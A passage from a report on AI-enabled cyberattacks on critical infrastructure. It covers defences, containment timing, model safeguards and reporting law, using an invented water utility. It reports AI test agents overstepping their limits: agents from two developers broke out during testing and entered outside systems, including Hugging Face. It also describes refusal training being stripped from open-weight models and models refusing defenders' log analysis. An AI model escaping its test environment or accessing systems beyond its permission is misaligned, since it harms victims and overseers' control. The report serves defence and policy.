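A more serious announcement followed within a month, on 2 December, when American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no patch can remove them, and users will have to move to different cryptographic methods.

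The companies have not named the affected cryptographic methods or published their own methods. They and the agencies say there is no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, agreed but called the discovery new and valid. Experts consulted on 3 December for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is still consistent with what is public, since a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

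Anthropic and OpenAI appear to take the threat seriously, as they have brought forward their own move to "post-quantum" encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This encryption is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it rests on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses of current methods. An American executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to move their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Water and power companies will probably be slower than both the AI companies and the agencies. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a utility's network plans could be exposed years after they were sent.

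The news did damage before anybody had exploited the flaws. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. An American official reassured the public that people "don't need to hoard food". As with the petrol queues of 2021, some of the loss came from people acting sensibly on poor information.

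### What insurers and central banks expect

The published loss scenarios start from different disasters, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked on two of them with Cambridge University's Centre for Risk Studies and on a third with the modelling company AIR. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Lee of the New York Fed studied payments between banks in 2020.

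| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American blackout (Lloyd's, 2015) | Malware damages 50 generators in the north-east; 93 million people lose power | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
| Cloud failure (Lloyd's, 2018) | One of the top three cloud providers is offline in the US for three to six days | About $7 billion to $15 billion |
| Attack on a payments system (Lloyd's, 2023) | Worldwide disruption, with output compared over five years | $3.5 trillion on average; $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion |
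| Attack on one large US bank (Eisenbach and colleagues, 2020) | One of the five most active banks can receive payments for a day but not send them | Serious effects on 38% of the payment network |

The blackout scenario requires attackers to wreck fifty generators. No publicly known cyberattack has come close to that, and the Polish and Ukrainian cases suggest it would be very hard. The cloud scenario is the most modest and probably the most realistic, as the accidental CrowdStrike outage caused losses of a similar order of magnitude. The $3.5 trillion estimate is spread over the whole world and five years, so it comes to less than 1% of global output in each year. It is also an average of three imagined severities, and Lloyd's members sell insurance against such events.

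None of these scenarios includes AI agents. Adding them would mostly change how often an attack succeeds and how many companies fail together, and only the bank study provides much evidence on how many fail together. That study also worked backwards from serious disruption to how small a bank could cause it, and found that interruptions that began at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could impair a significant part of the system.

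## Defences that can stop the spread

To disrupt payments elsewhere, an intruder in a small bank must get from the first stolen password to the payment system, and the bank can stop the intruder at any step. Northmere Water can defend itself in the same way. According to Martin, established good practice would have prevented nearly all the agent-driven attacks that the NCSC had seen by late November. But good practice has to cover every system a company owns, because agents are very good at finding a forgotten one.

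### Entry: fewer exposed systems and faster patches

An intruder can't guess the password of a machine they can't reach. *Feds’ Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure* (gHale, 2026) summarises CISA's guidance, which asks organisations to find everything they have on the internet, take down whatever doesn't need to be there and secure the rest. Attackers already use public search engines for connected devices to find exposed systems. The July attacks on American water systems are the best evidence for this defence, because most of the targets were controllers wired to a mobile modem. A private connection would have closed that route even where the password was weak.

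The hard part is making a complete list. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a short guide for organisations that run essential services, suggests scanning from outside and comparing the results with the company's own inventory and the list of systems its IT provider monitors. Any system that the scan finds but neither record includes is a gap. CISA does this scanning free for American operators. But a modem at one of Northmere's remote pumping stations would probably have an address belonging to the phone company, so a scan of Northmere's own addresses would miss it and somebody would have to visit the station to find it.

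Patching protects the systems that must stay online. In June CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is bad on all four counts. They must also check whether anyone broke in before the fix, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. The order binds only federal agencies, but FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave its suppliers until 7 December to adopt matching rules. CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet that deadline, according to Butera, a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, an association for defence and security technology.

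Fixing flaws within three days would be a big improvement for most companies. Verizon's 2025 study of breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in internet-facing devices such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. Three days may still be too slow. The FBI guide cites a security firm's finding that attackers start scanning for a flaw 15 minutes after it is announced. Scanning is far from breaking in, and the firm sells protection, but an attacker who can build an exploit in an afternoon would still have more than two days to use it.

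The number of patches is also likely to rise. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession, according to The Record. Northmere's four IT staff can't install every patch at once, so the order matters. The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), recommends starting with weaknesses on a path to critical systems, even if they rank low on a standard severity list.

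Control systems take even longer to patch. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* argues that they can't meet a three-day deadline, so the owner's best option is to take them off the internet. Ampyx is a consultancy with services to sell, but its argument is sound. To update a dosing controller, Northmere may have to stop part of a treatment works, test the new software and wait for the manufacturer to approve it. No patch exists for a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about.

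### Movement: narrow permissions and credentials that expire

An intruder can do only what the stolen accounts allow, so each account should have only the permissions its job requires. Northmere's billing software, for example, needs access to customers' addresses and meter readings, but not permission to send email in the company's name at any hour. At Hugging Face, a limit on one server's credentials stopped an OpenAI agent from reading more of the network's secrets.

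Agents make this defence harder to maintain because they check permissions so quickly. The FBI's November notice describes ARTEX agents testing what stolen cloud credentials could do, taking less than a second per check, and listing more than 110,000 entries in a directory of accounts and machines. A company might review its accounts once a year, but an intruder's agent can review them on the first night and find an old contractor account that still has administrator rights.

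Leaked credentials do less damage if they expire quickly. The FBI wants companies to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only a particular task. If the 14 Hugging Face tokens had each lasted only an hour, they would almost certainly have expired before OpenAI's agents found them in a public dataset.

An hour is still enough time for an intruder with a fresh stolen token to do damage. The changes to one ConnectWise customer's tenant took about five minutes. ConnectWise's programs already used temporary tokens, but the attackers held the longer-lasting credential that produced them and could request a new one at any time. A supplier can keep that credential in a hardware module that uses it without revealing it. An intruder on the supplier's server might still use the module there, but couldn't copy the credential and sign in from elsewhere after losing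 access to the server.

The measured evidence is better for defences that protect people's accounts. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that requiring a second proof of identity reduced the risk of a break-in by about 99%, and by 98.6% even when the password had leaked. Microsoft sells such products, and the study predates current AI agents. Still, the Taiwanese systems that accepted 84 of 85 stolen accounts didn't require a second proof. CISA recommends a second proof that resists phishing, such as a physical key that doesn't work on a fake website. These measures don't protect an application identity, because no person is present to provide the second proof.

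Security software on each machine also helps. The FBI found that it blocked some attempts to reach the servers that manage accounts. According to the same notice, however, AI agents listed the Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's software. If Northmere has protected 380 of its 400 computers, an agent with such a list can concentrate on the other 20.

### Crossing: limits on suppliers and quick revocation

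Northmere can reduce its exposure to suppliers by deleting approvals it no longer uses and narrowing the rest. The pump maker's maintenance connection could stay off until an engineer opens it for an agreed hour. The ConnectWise case is good evidence for deleting approvals, because the stolen credential gave no access to tenants that had never approved the application.

Northmere needs to be able to end the remaining access quickly, but blocking an account's new sign-ins may leave an open session running, according to the FBI guide. Changing a password doesn't help if the intruder came in through an application that a user approved. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) explains that such access ends only when the victim invalidates the application's token. Northmere would then have to look for credentials the intruder had added,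 like the secrets valid until 2028 that were found in one ConnectWise customer's tenant.

The guide describes a simple test in which the tester opens a session with a practice account, disables the account, and checks whether the session ends while other users carry on working. Northmere should ask its managed service provider to demonstrate this before an emergency.

Suppliers can revoke access for everyone at once. ConnectWise did, but only after its customers' tenants had been open to the intruder for about two days. Customers could have acted earlier, but most had no reason to, because the backup service was signing in as usual. A better warning sign would be a supplier's program doing something outside its usual work, such as a backup program giving someone an administrator role. Northmere could set a rule to block that.

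The hardest case for Northmere is a breach of its managed service provider. Northmere's IT staff would then have to lock out the company that provides their night cover, using administrator accounts that the provider doesn't control. They should create those accounts now and keep the passwords offline.

### Loss of service: separation, safety systems and manual work

Segmentation turns the layers of the industrial network between Northmere's office and its pumps into barriers. Firewalls usually separate the layers, but a firewall is software with settings, and agents are good at finding bad settings. A one-way data link is stricter. It has a light transmitter on the plant side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the office side. Managers still get their flow figures, but an intruder in the office can't send a command back over the link because the office side has no transmitter. American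 nuclear plants use such links to isolate important systems.

The drawback is that nobody can fix a pump remotely. If engineers get around this by fitting a modem or carrying files in on USB sticks, they create another way in for attackers. The link also doesn't protect a controller that is already on the internet.

In July 2026 CISA and allied agencies published guidance on building dedicated isolation points into operational technology (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*), so that operators can cut vital equipment off from other networks while it continues to provide its service. In *CI Fortify*, Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial monitoring, uses that name for the guidance and traces it to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Colonial Pipeline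 stopped pumping in 2021 because it couldn't be confident of such a separation.

That confidence comes from rehearsal. The first time Northmere disconnects its treatment works, it may discover that control-room staff can no longer log on because they sign in through the office directory. It is much better to learn that during a rehearsal than during an attack.

If an intruder reaches the controllers, an independent safety system can still prevent harm, as it did at the Saudi plant by shutting the plant down. But if a water company's shutdown outlasts its stored water, customers lose their supply. Operating equipment by hand can maintain service in the meantime. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015, and in 2019 the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro kept much of its production going by hand after ransomware disabled its computers, though the attack cost it tens of millions of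 dollars.

AI agents don't make a hand-operated valve easier to hack, but they can strain manual operation by attacking many companies at once, so that the companies can't borrow staff from each other. Manual operation can also fail through neglect, because a valve that nobody has turned for ten years may have seized. The evidence for all these last barriers comes from a few incidents with human attackers, so little is known about how the barriers would perform against today's best agents.

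### The timing condition

Some intruders will get in anyway, and the defenders then have to contain them before they reach something that matters:

detection time + decision time + containment time < spread time

Detection time and spread time are both measured from the intruder's first access. After detecting the intruder, defenders still have to decide to act and then carry out the containment. If an intruder gains privileged access in three hours, as in some of the recent ARTEX attacks, Northmere's team would be too slow. It needs four hours: one to notice the intruder, two and a half to reach a director who can approve a disconnection, and half an hour to disconnect. By then the intruder has had administrator rights for an hour and may have added new accounts. An automatic rule that completes all three stages in ten minutes would finish two hours and 50 minutes before the intruder gained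 those rights.

The ten-minute figure holds only if the break-in itself looks suspicious. If the intruder uses a valid password and does nothing odd until two hours and 55 minutes have passed, containment under the same rule finishes five minutes too late because detection came so late.

The team could also contain the attack in time without automation. If the on-call technician already had permission to disconnect the affected machines, the decision might take ten minutes and the whole response an hour and 40 minutes. This change would take almost no resources, because it only removes the time spent trying to wake a director. Northmere could instead slow the intruder with better network segmentation. If that added 90 minutes to the spread, even the original four-hour response would finish half an hour before the intruder did.

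The FBI guide gives several measures of attackers' speed, which the table compares with these three responses.

| What the attacker did | Time | Four-hour team | Team with advance approval (1 hour 40 minutes) | Automatic rule (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed one ConnectWise customer's tenant (from the earlier account) | About 5 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Moved beyond the first system (criminal intruders' average, 2025) | 29 minutes | Too late | Too late | In time |
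| Stole data (fastest quarter of one firm's cases, 2025) | 72 minutes | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Gained privileged access (some ARTEX attacks) | Just under 3 hours | Too late | In time | In time |

The 29-minute and 72-minute figures were reported by two security companies, which generally benefit when customers worry about speed. The 29-minute figure is an average, so some intruders were faster. No response in the table would have been fast enough to prevent the changes in the ConnectWise customer's tenant. Only limits set beforehand on what the application could change would have stopped them.

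### The FBI's advice on automation and approval

The FBI has started Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations respond to fast, AI-driven intrusions (Otto (2026), *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). Part of the campaign concerns who may approve an action that could interrupt a critical service (Mboizi (2026), *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*). CISA also wants faster containment (Eddy (2026), *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). In its alert, it tells each organisation to name the people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has approved and tested in advance.

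The FBI's notice of 5 December goes furthest. It recommends that core containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, run automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. Read alone, it could lead a water company to automate too much. The Countershift guide is more careful, and divides the decisions like this:

- Some protections act automatically. These should be narrow and easy to reverse.
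- The on-call responder may take other steps on standing authority, such as disabling an account or restricting a remote connection.
- Any action that could interrupt an essential service stays with the person who has authority over that service. That person writes down in advance what would justify taking it offline, such as confirmed attacker control of the systems that run it, and names a deputy.

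The guide also calls for proof that these measures work. A test should show that an automatic protection takes effect, notifies somebody and can be reversed by the person responsible for doing so. An exercise should require the deputy to make a decision without being able to reach the usual approver. At Northmere, the exercise might reveal that the deputy's phone number is out of date.

In its notice, the FBI also says that any AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices must be designed so that it can't make payments, alter records or change settings until a person has validated the action. That rule would stop a stranger's email from making Northmere's customer-service agent change an account. It wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from replying with another household's details, because sending a reply isn't on the FBI's list. To prevent that, Northmere would have to limit the agent to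 the records of the customer who wrote in, or have staff check its replies, though a clerk who checks 300 a day will probably miss some leaks.

### When isolation itself stops the service

Defenders work on systems that people are using, so their mistakes can cause disruption. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders therefore can't use AI as freely as attackers do. A failed exploit usually does an attacker little harm, but a bad patch can take down a company's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can break part of its business. As Martin reports, Chismon thinks some board members would mind an outage caused by a botched defence about as much as one caused by an attack, although they "can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". In 2024, a faulty file in CrowdStrike's security product caused an outage.

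An attacker might trigger the defence on purpose. The group behind the ConnectWise campaign locked many accounts by guessing passwords. If Northmere's rule disconnected the control room after ten failed logins, an intruder could blind the operators with ten wrong guesses.

False alarms add up. Suppose Northmere's rule watches 400 accounts and wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. That is 0.4 false alarms a day, or about 146 a year. The company will tolerate them if each one only logs an employee out for ten minutes, but stopping a treatment works that often would do more damage than any known attack on a water company.

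The usual answer is to vary the response by system. The NCSC's framework judges the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The FBI guide adds that some industrial and safety systems are safer in a restricted mode than fully stopped, for example with access only for known users. Northmere's rules might look like this:

| Action | Who decides | Why |
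|---|---|---|
| End one office user's session | Automatic | One person logs in again |
| Suspend the billing software's access | Automatic, with a review within an hour | Bills go out late, but the water keeps running |
| Turn off the pump maker's remote connection | On-call technician | Repairs may take longer |
| Cut the link between office and treatment works | On-call technician, once a rehearsal has shown that the works runs without it | Managers lose their figures |
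| Stop a treatment works | Works manager or deputy | The town may lose its water |

This defence works well for most of the network, but it depends on Northmere knowing which systems rely on which. The FBI asks companies to draw a simple map of those dependencies. A harder problem is that the most important systems get the slowest response, because a person has to decide. A treatment plant therefore needs more barriers than the billing system, so that its manager has time to take the call and make the decision.

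### AI on the defenders' side

According to a Five Eyes statement published by the NSA, AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks, but it also gives defenders powerful tools. Chismon points out that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, whereas a defending agent often can't tell whether it has made anything safer. He says defenders can't yet rely on autonomous agents, and recommends starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

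Britain's Cyber Shield programme aims to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches in real time. The FBI already recommends automated testing, similar to the red agents' work, to find routes to higher privileges before an attacker does. A blue agent that can disconnect machines raises the same problems as automatic isolation, and the NCSC accepts that nobody has solved them.

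Repairing software suits AI better, because a program can check whether a patch stops the original attack and leaves ordinary functions working. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 68%, at an average cost of roughly $150 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Models have improved a great deal since then.

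Developers have tried to give defenders a head start with the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said at the launch that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, because someone has to write and test each repair and thousands of customers then have to install it. Defenders need to finish this work before an open model catches up.

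Northmere doesn't make software, so it would benefit only indirectly, when its suppliers fix their products and its staff install the updates. Smaller utilities are worse off. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four-fifths of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many have no IT staff. If the best hacking model found 200 flaws in such a utility's systems, the work of fixing them would fall to someone who also has other duties, such as reading the meters.

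Those utilities need somebody to do the work. CISA's free scanning helps with the first step, and in 2024 the volunteer scheme DEF CON Franklin began sending security experts to a handful of small water systems, out of 50,000. Contractors may be a better place to start, since they had set up similar networks for some of the July victims. A contractor who corrected their standard design could protect every future customer, though somebody would still have to visit the existing ones.

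### Model safeguards and account bans

AI developers also try to stop attackers from using their models. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who get round those measures. Anthropic closed the accounts of the espionage group it caught in 2025. It later analysed 832 cases of AI-enabled threats from March 2025 to March 2026, and in 67% of them the hackers had used AI to prepare attacks, according to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026).

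The company caught people in those 832 cases, but nobody outside it can say how many attacks the bans prevented. That would require knowing how many people it missed, and how many of those it caught gave up instead of opening another account or switching to another model.

ARTEX users prefer Chinese models, which the FBI attributes partly to those models' lack of visible guardrails. This is indirect evidence that safeguards affect attackers' choices. Safeguards probably keep some criminals away from the strongest models, which gives defenders time to patch. But they can also get in defenders' way, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models refused to analyse their attack logs.

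Account bans and filters don't work on an open-weight model that attackers run themselves, and its refusal training is easy to remove. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, removed it from the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 in about a minute and from the larger one in about half an hour, using a single graphics processor. These models are old, but the method only needs access to the weights. So Northmere has to plan for an intruder whose model won't refuse any request, even if the leading companies' safeguards work perfectly.

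## What the law requires of operators, suppliers and AI developers

CISA and the FBI can advise Northmere to segment its network or make its credentials expire sooner, but they usually can't force it to. The binding rules come from various other laws, most of which place duties on the organisation that is broken into. A developer whose AI agent breaks in has far fewer duties.

The deadline for reporting an incident is usually counted from when an organisation becomes aware of it, so a company that hasn't noticed an attack has no deadline to meet. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were in this position until Anthropic contacted them.

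### Operators

| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Reporting deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in 18 sectors with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million; some smaller ones | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; €7 million or 1.4% for less critical organisations |
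| NERC CIP (US) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Protect the computers that the grid depends on | One hour after identifying a reportable break-in; the end of the next day for some failed attempts | About $1.5 million per violation per day |
| CIRCIA (US), not yet in effect | In the 2024 draft, larger organisations in 16 sectors and some small ones, such as water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Report incidents and keep the evidence | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No fine for a missed report, but CISA can issue a subpoena and a court can punish refusal |
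| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Listed assets, such as a water utility with at least 100,000 connections | Keep a risk management programme | 12 hours if the incident significantly affects the service, otherwise 72 | For a missed report, A$82,500 for a company at the 2025 rate |

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU government has to write it into national law. They had until 17 October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 to finish. Directors must approve their organisation's security measures and can be personally liable for failures. Organisations must report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption. Northmere might therefore have to report an intruder who reached its treatment works but changed nothing.

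The American grid standards have been binding for much longer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes them, and a federal regulator approves them and oversees enforcement. Control centres that run large areas face the strictest rules, and small power plants face much lighter ones. Since April 2026, though, the owners of small sites have needed a way to cut off a supplier's remote access. The standards leave out most of the local lines that bring electricity to homes. The companies that hackers attacked in Ukraine in 2015 ran such lines, so similar American companies could fall largely outside the rules.

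Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but operators don't have to follow it until CISA's final rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November. For now, Mascellino writes, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. However, the grid standards separately require power companies to send it their reports. If Northmere were an American company, it would have no duty to tell CISA about an attack, even if an AI agent stole every customer record.

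Australia sets the shortest deadline for water companies to report a cyberattack, but the fine for missing it is tiny by European standards. The government's stronger tool is a last-resort power to direct a company's response to a serious attack or send in its own specialists.

### Suppliers

NIS2 requires operators to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, which in practice mostly means writing security terms into contracts. Northmere could require its billing supplier to report a break-in within a day, but it has much less influence over the companies its suppliers depend on. Before the Kaseya attack, for example, a duty to check direct suppliers would have required the supermarket chain Coop to check the firm that used Kaseya's software, but not Kaseya itself.

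Some suppliers also have duties of their own.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Reporting deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Cloud and managed service providers above the size threshold | The same as for operators | The same as for operators | The same as for operators |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, whatever their size | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents; build secure products from December 2027 | 24 hours, then 72; final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour report for an incident | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
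| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the suppliers that supervisors name as critical | Control technology risks, including through supplier contracts | For the financial firm, four hours after classifying an incident as major and at most 24 after learning of it | Set nationally for financial firms; for critical suppliers, 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months |
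| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK), not yet law | Medium and large managed service providers, data centres, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical | Manage risks and tell affected customers | 24 hours, then 72 | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the version ministers introduced |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. They also cover products that customers bought years ago. If the Act covers Northmere's pumps, their maker would have to report an attack even on an old controller. Inserting malicious code into a software update would count as a severe incident. Services that run entirely online mostly come under NIS2 instead.

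The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, goes furthest in supervising suppliers directly. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A backup firm with a few banks among its customers would be unlikely to be named, so each bank would have to control the risk through its own contract with the firm.

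British ministers introduced their bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Until it passes, regulations from 2018 apply, which don't cover managed service providers. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the new rules would apply to any company that provides relevant services in Britain, wherever it is based, but would cover fewer kinds of organisation than NIS2.

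Regulators could designate even a small firm as a critical supplier if its failure would seriously disrupt essential services, but written evidence to UK Parliament objected that designation comes without baseline duties, which ministers would have to add in later regulations. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. That power might keep a hostile company's equipment out of a power station, but it would have done little about an ordinary American supplier such as ConnectWise.

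### AI developers

The EU AI Act is the main binding law on the companies that build AI models. Its strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

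These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties applied but the AI Office could not yet enforce them, and OpenAI may use that timing to contest any enforcement.

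#### The research exemption

The bigger dispute is whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. The Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents broke out during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

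The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that description well, even though it reached Hugging Face's real servers. Regulators could also treat the break-ins as evidence that the developers had failed to assess their models' risks properly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as such a failure even during internal research. That argument looks stronger for a model that the developer also sells than for one it kept for internal use.

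The Commission may soon have to decide how to proceed. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies, Stanciuc writes. A formal investigation could end in a fine, but opening one would not mean that either company had broken the law.

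#### American commitments

In the United States, the main federal measure is voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might be expected to check them. The accord covers the companies that agreed to it, whatever their size, and carries no statutory fine because it is voluntary. Neither deadline concerns notifying the victim of a breach.

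A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Large developers that fail to do so can be fined up to $1 million. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't qualify on that ground.

### Who must tell whom: an invented case

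Suppose Northmere Water is in an EU country and keeps its backups with Holdfast, an invented firm with 120 staff in the same country. Holdfast runs an online backup service and sells a program that customers install on their servers. At 11 pm on a Friday, an agent that an American developer is testing reaches the internet. It exploits a flaw in Holdfast's program, gets into the backup service and copies Northmere's files, which include customers' bank details and a password for the pump maker's maintenance connection. The agent never uses the password, and the water keeps running.

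Holdfast discovers the intrusion at 9 am on Monday and tells Northmere at 9 am on Wednesday. The developer finds out four weeks later, when it reviews its old test logs. Besides the laws above, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the bank details.

| Who tells whom | Deadline | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Holdfast tells the national cyber authority about the break-in | Warning by 9 am Tuesday, fuller report by 9 am Thursday, final report within a month of that | NIS2 |
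| Holdfast tells the national response team and ENISA about the exploited flaw | The same times on Tuesday and Thursday; final report 14 days after a fix is available | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Holdfast tells Northmere | "Without undue delay" | GDPR; also NIS2 if the incident is likely to affect the service |
| Northmere tells the national cyber authority | Warning by 9 am Thursday, fuller report by 9 am Saturday, if the incident is significant for Northmere | NIS2 |
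| Northmere tells the data protection regulator | 9 am Saturday | GDPR |
| Northmere tells its customers | Without undue delay, if the theft puts them at high risk | GDPR |
| The developer tells the AI Office | Without undue delay, if this is a "serious incident" and the exemption doesn't apply | AI Act |
| The developer tells Holdfast or Northmere | None | No clear duty |

By Wednesday morning, somebody else has had a password to Northmere's pumps for up to four days and ten hours. Holdfast must warn the authority within 24 hours, but it has no fixed deadline for warning Northmere, which needs to change the password. A regulator might decide that two days was too slow, but only afterwards.

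Northmere then has to judge whether the incident is significant. The water never stopped, but the test includes what an incident could cause, and the theft of a password that an attacker could use to interfere with the pumps probably meets it. If the backups had contained only old invoices, Northmere might have had nothing to report under NIS2.

The rules for AI developers are the weakest part of the system. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Only the last could apply here, because of the bank details, and that is debatable. Even if it does apply, the developer would report to Brussels. Yet the developer may be the only party that knows where the agent put the stolen files. Criminal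 law is a poor substitute, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended the break-in.

If Holdfast had only 40 staff and a turnover of €6 million, NIS2 would probably not cover it. The Cyber Resilience Act would still apply, but a firm that small can't be fined for missing the 24-hour warning deadline. Northmere's best protection would then be a contract clause requiring Holdfast to call within 24 hours.

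The country matters too:

- **Britain.** The 2018 regulations require a water company to report only an incident that significantly affects its supply, so Northmere would have nothing to report under them. The bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that haven't yet disrupted a service, according to Business Quarter. It would also make a provider like Holdfast identify and tell affected customers, but only after it had filed its full report, which could be three days after the discovery.
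- **Australia.** Northmere would probably have 72 hours, because the theft of confidential information about a critical asset can count as an incident.
- **United States.** State laws would probably require a notice to customers about their bank details. Nobody would have to tell CISA until CIRCIA takes effect. The 2024 draft does cover access that an intruder gains through a supplier, so Northmere would then have 72 hours.

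### Australia after the Medicare breach

In the Medicare breach, the AI developer had no clear duty to tell the victim. Australia's critical infrastructure act was little help, because it puts its reporting duties on the owner of an asset and generally leaves out assets that the federal government owns.

The government has so far responded with a taskforce and a plan for an AI safety law in 2027. To prevent a repeat, that law would need to set a deadline for a developer to warn the owner of any system its agent enters. The owner would also need to publish an address for these warnings and have someone check it at all hours.

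### Wider duties, and what they would cost

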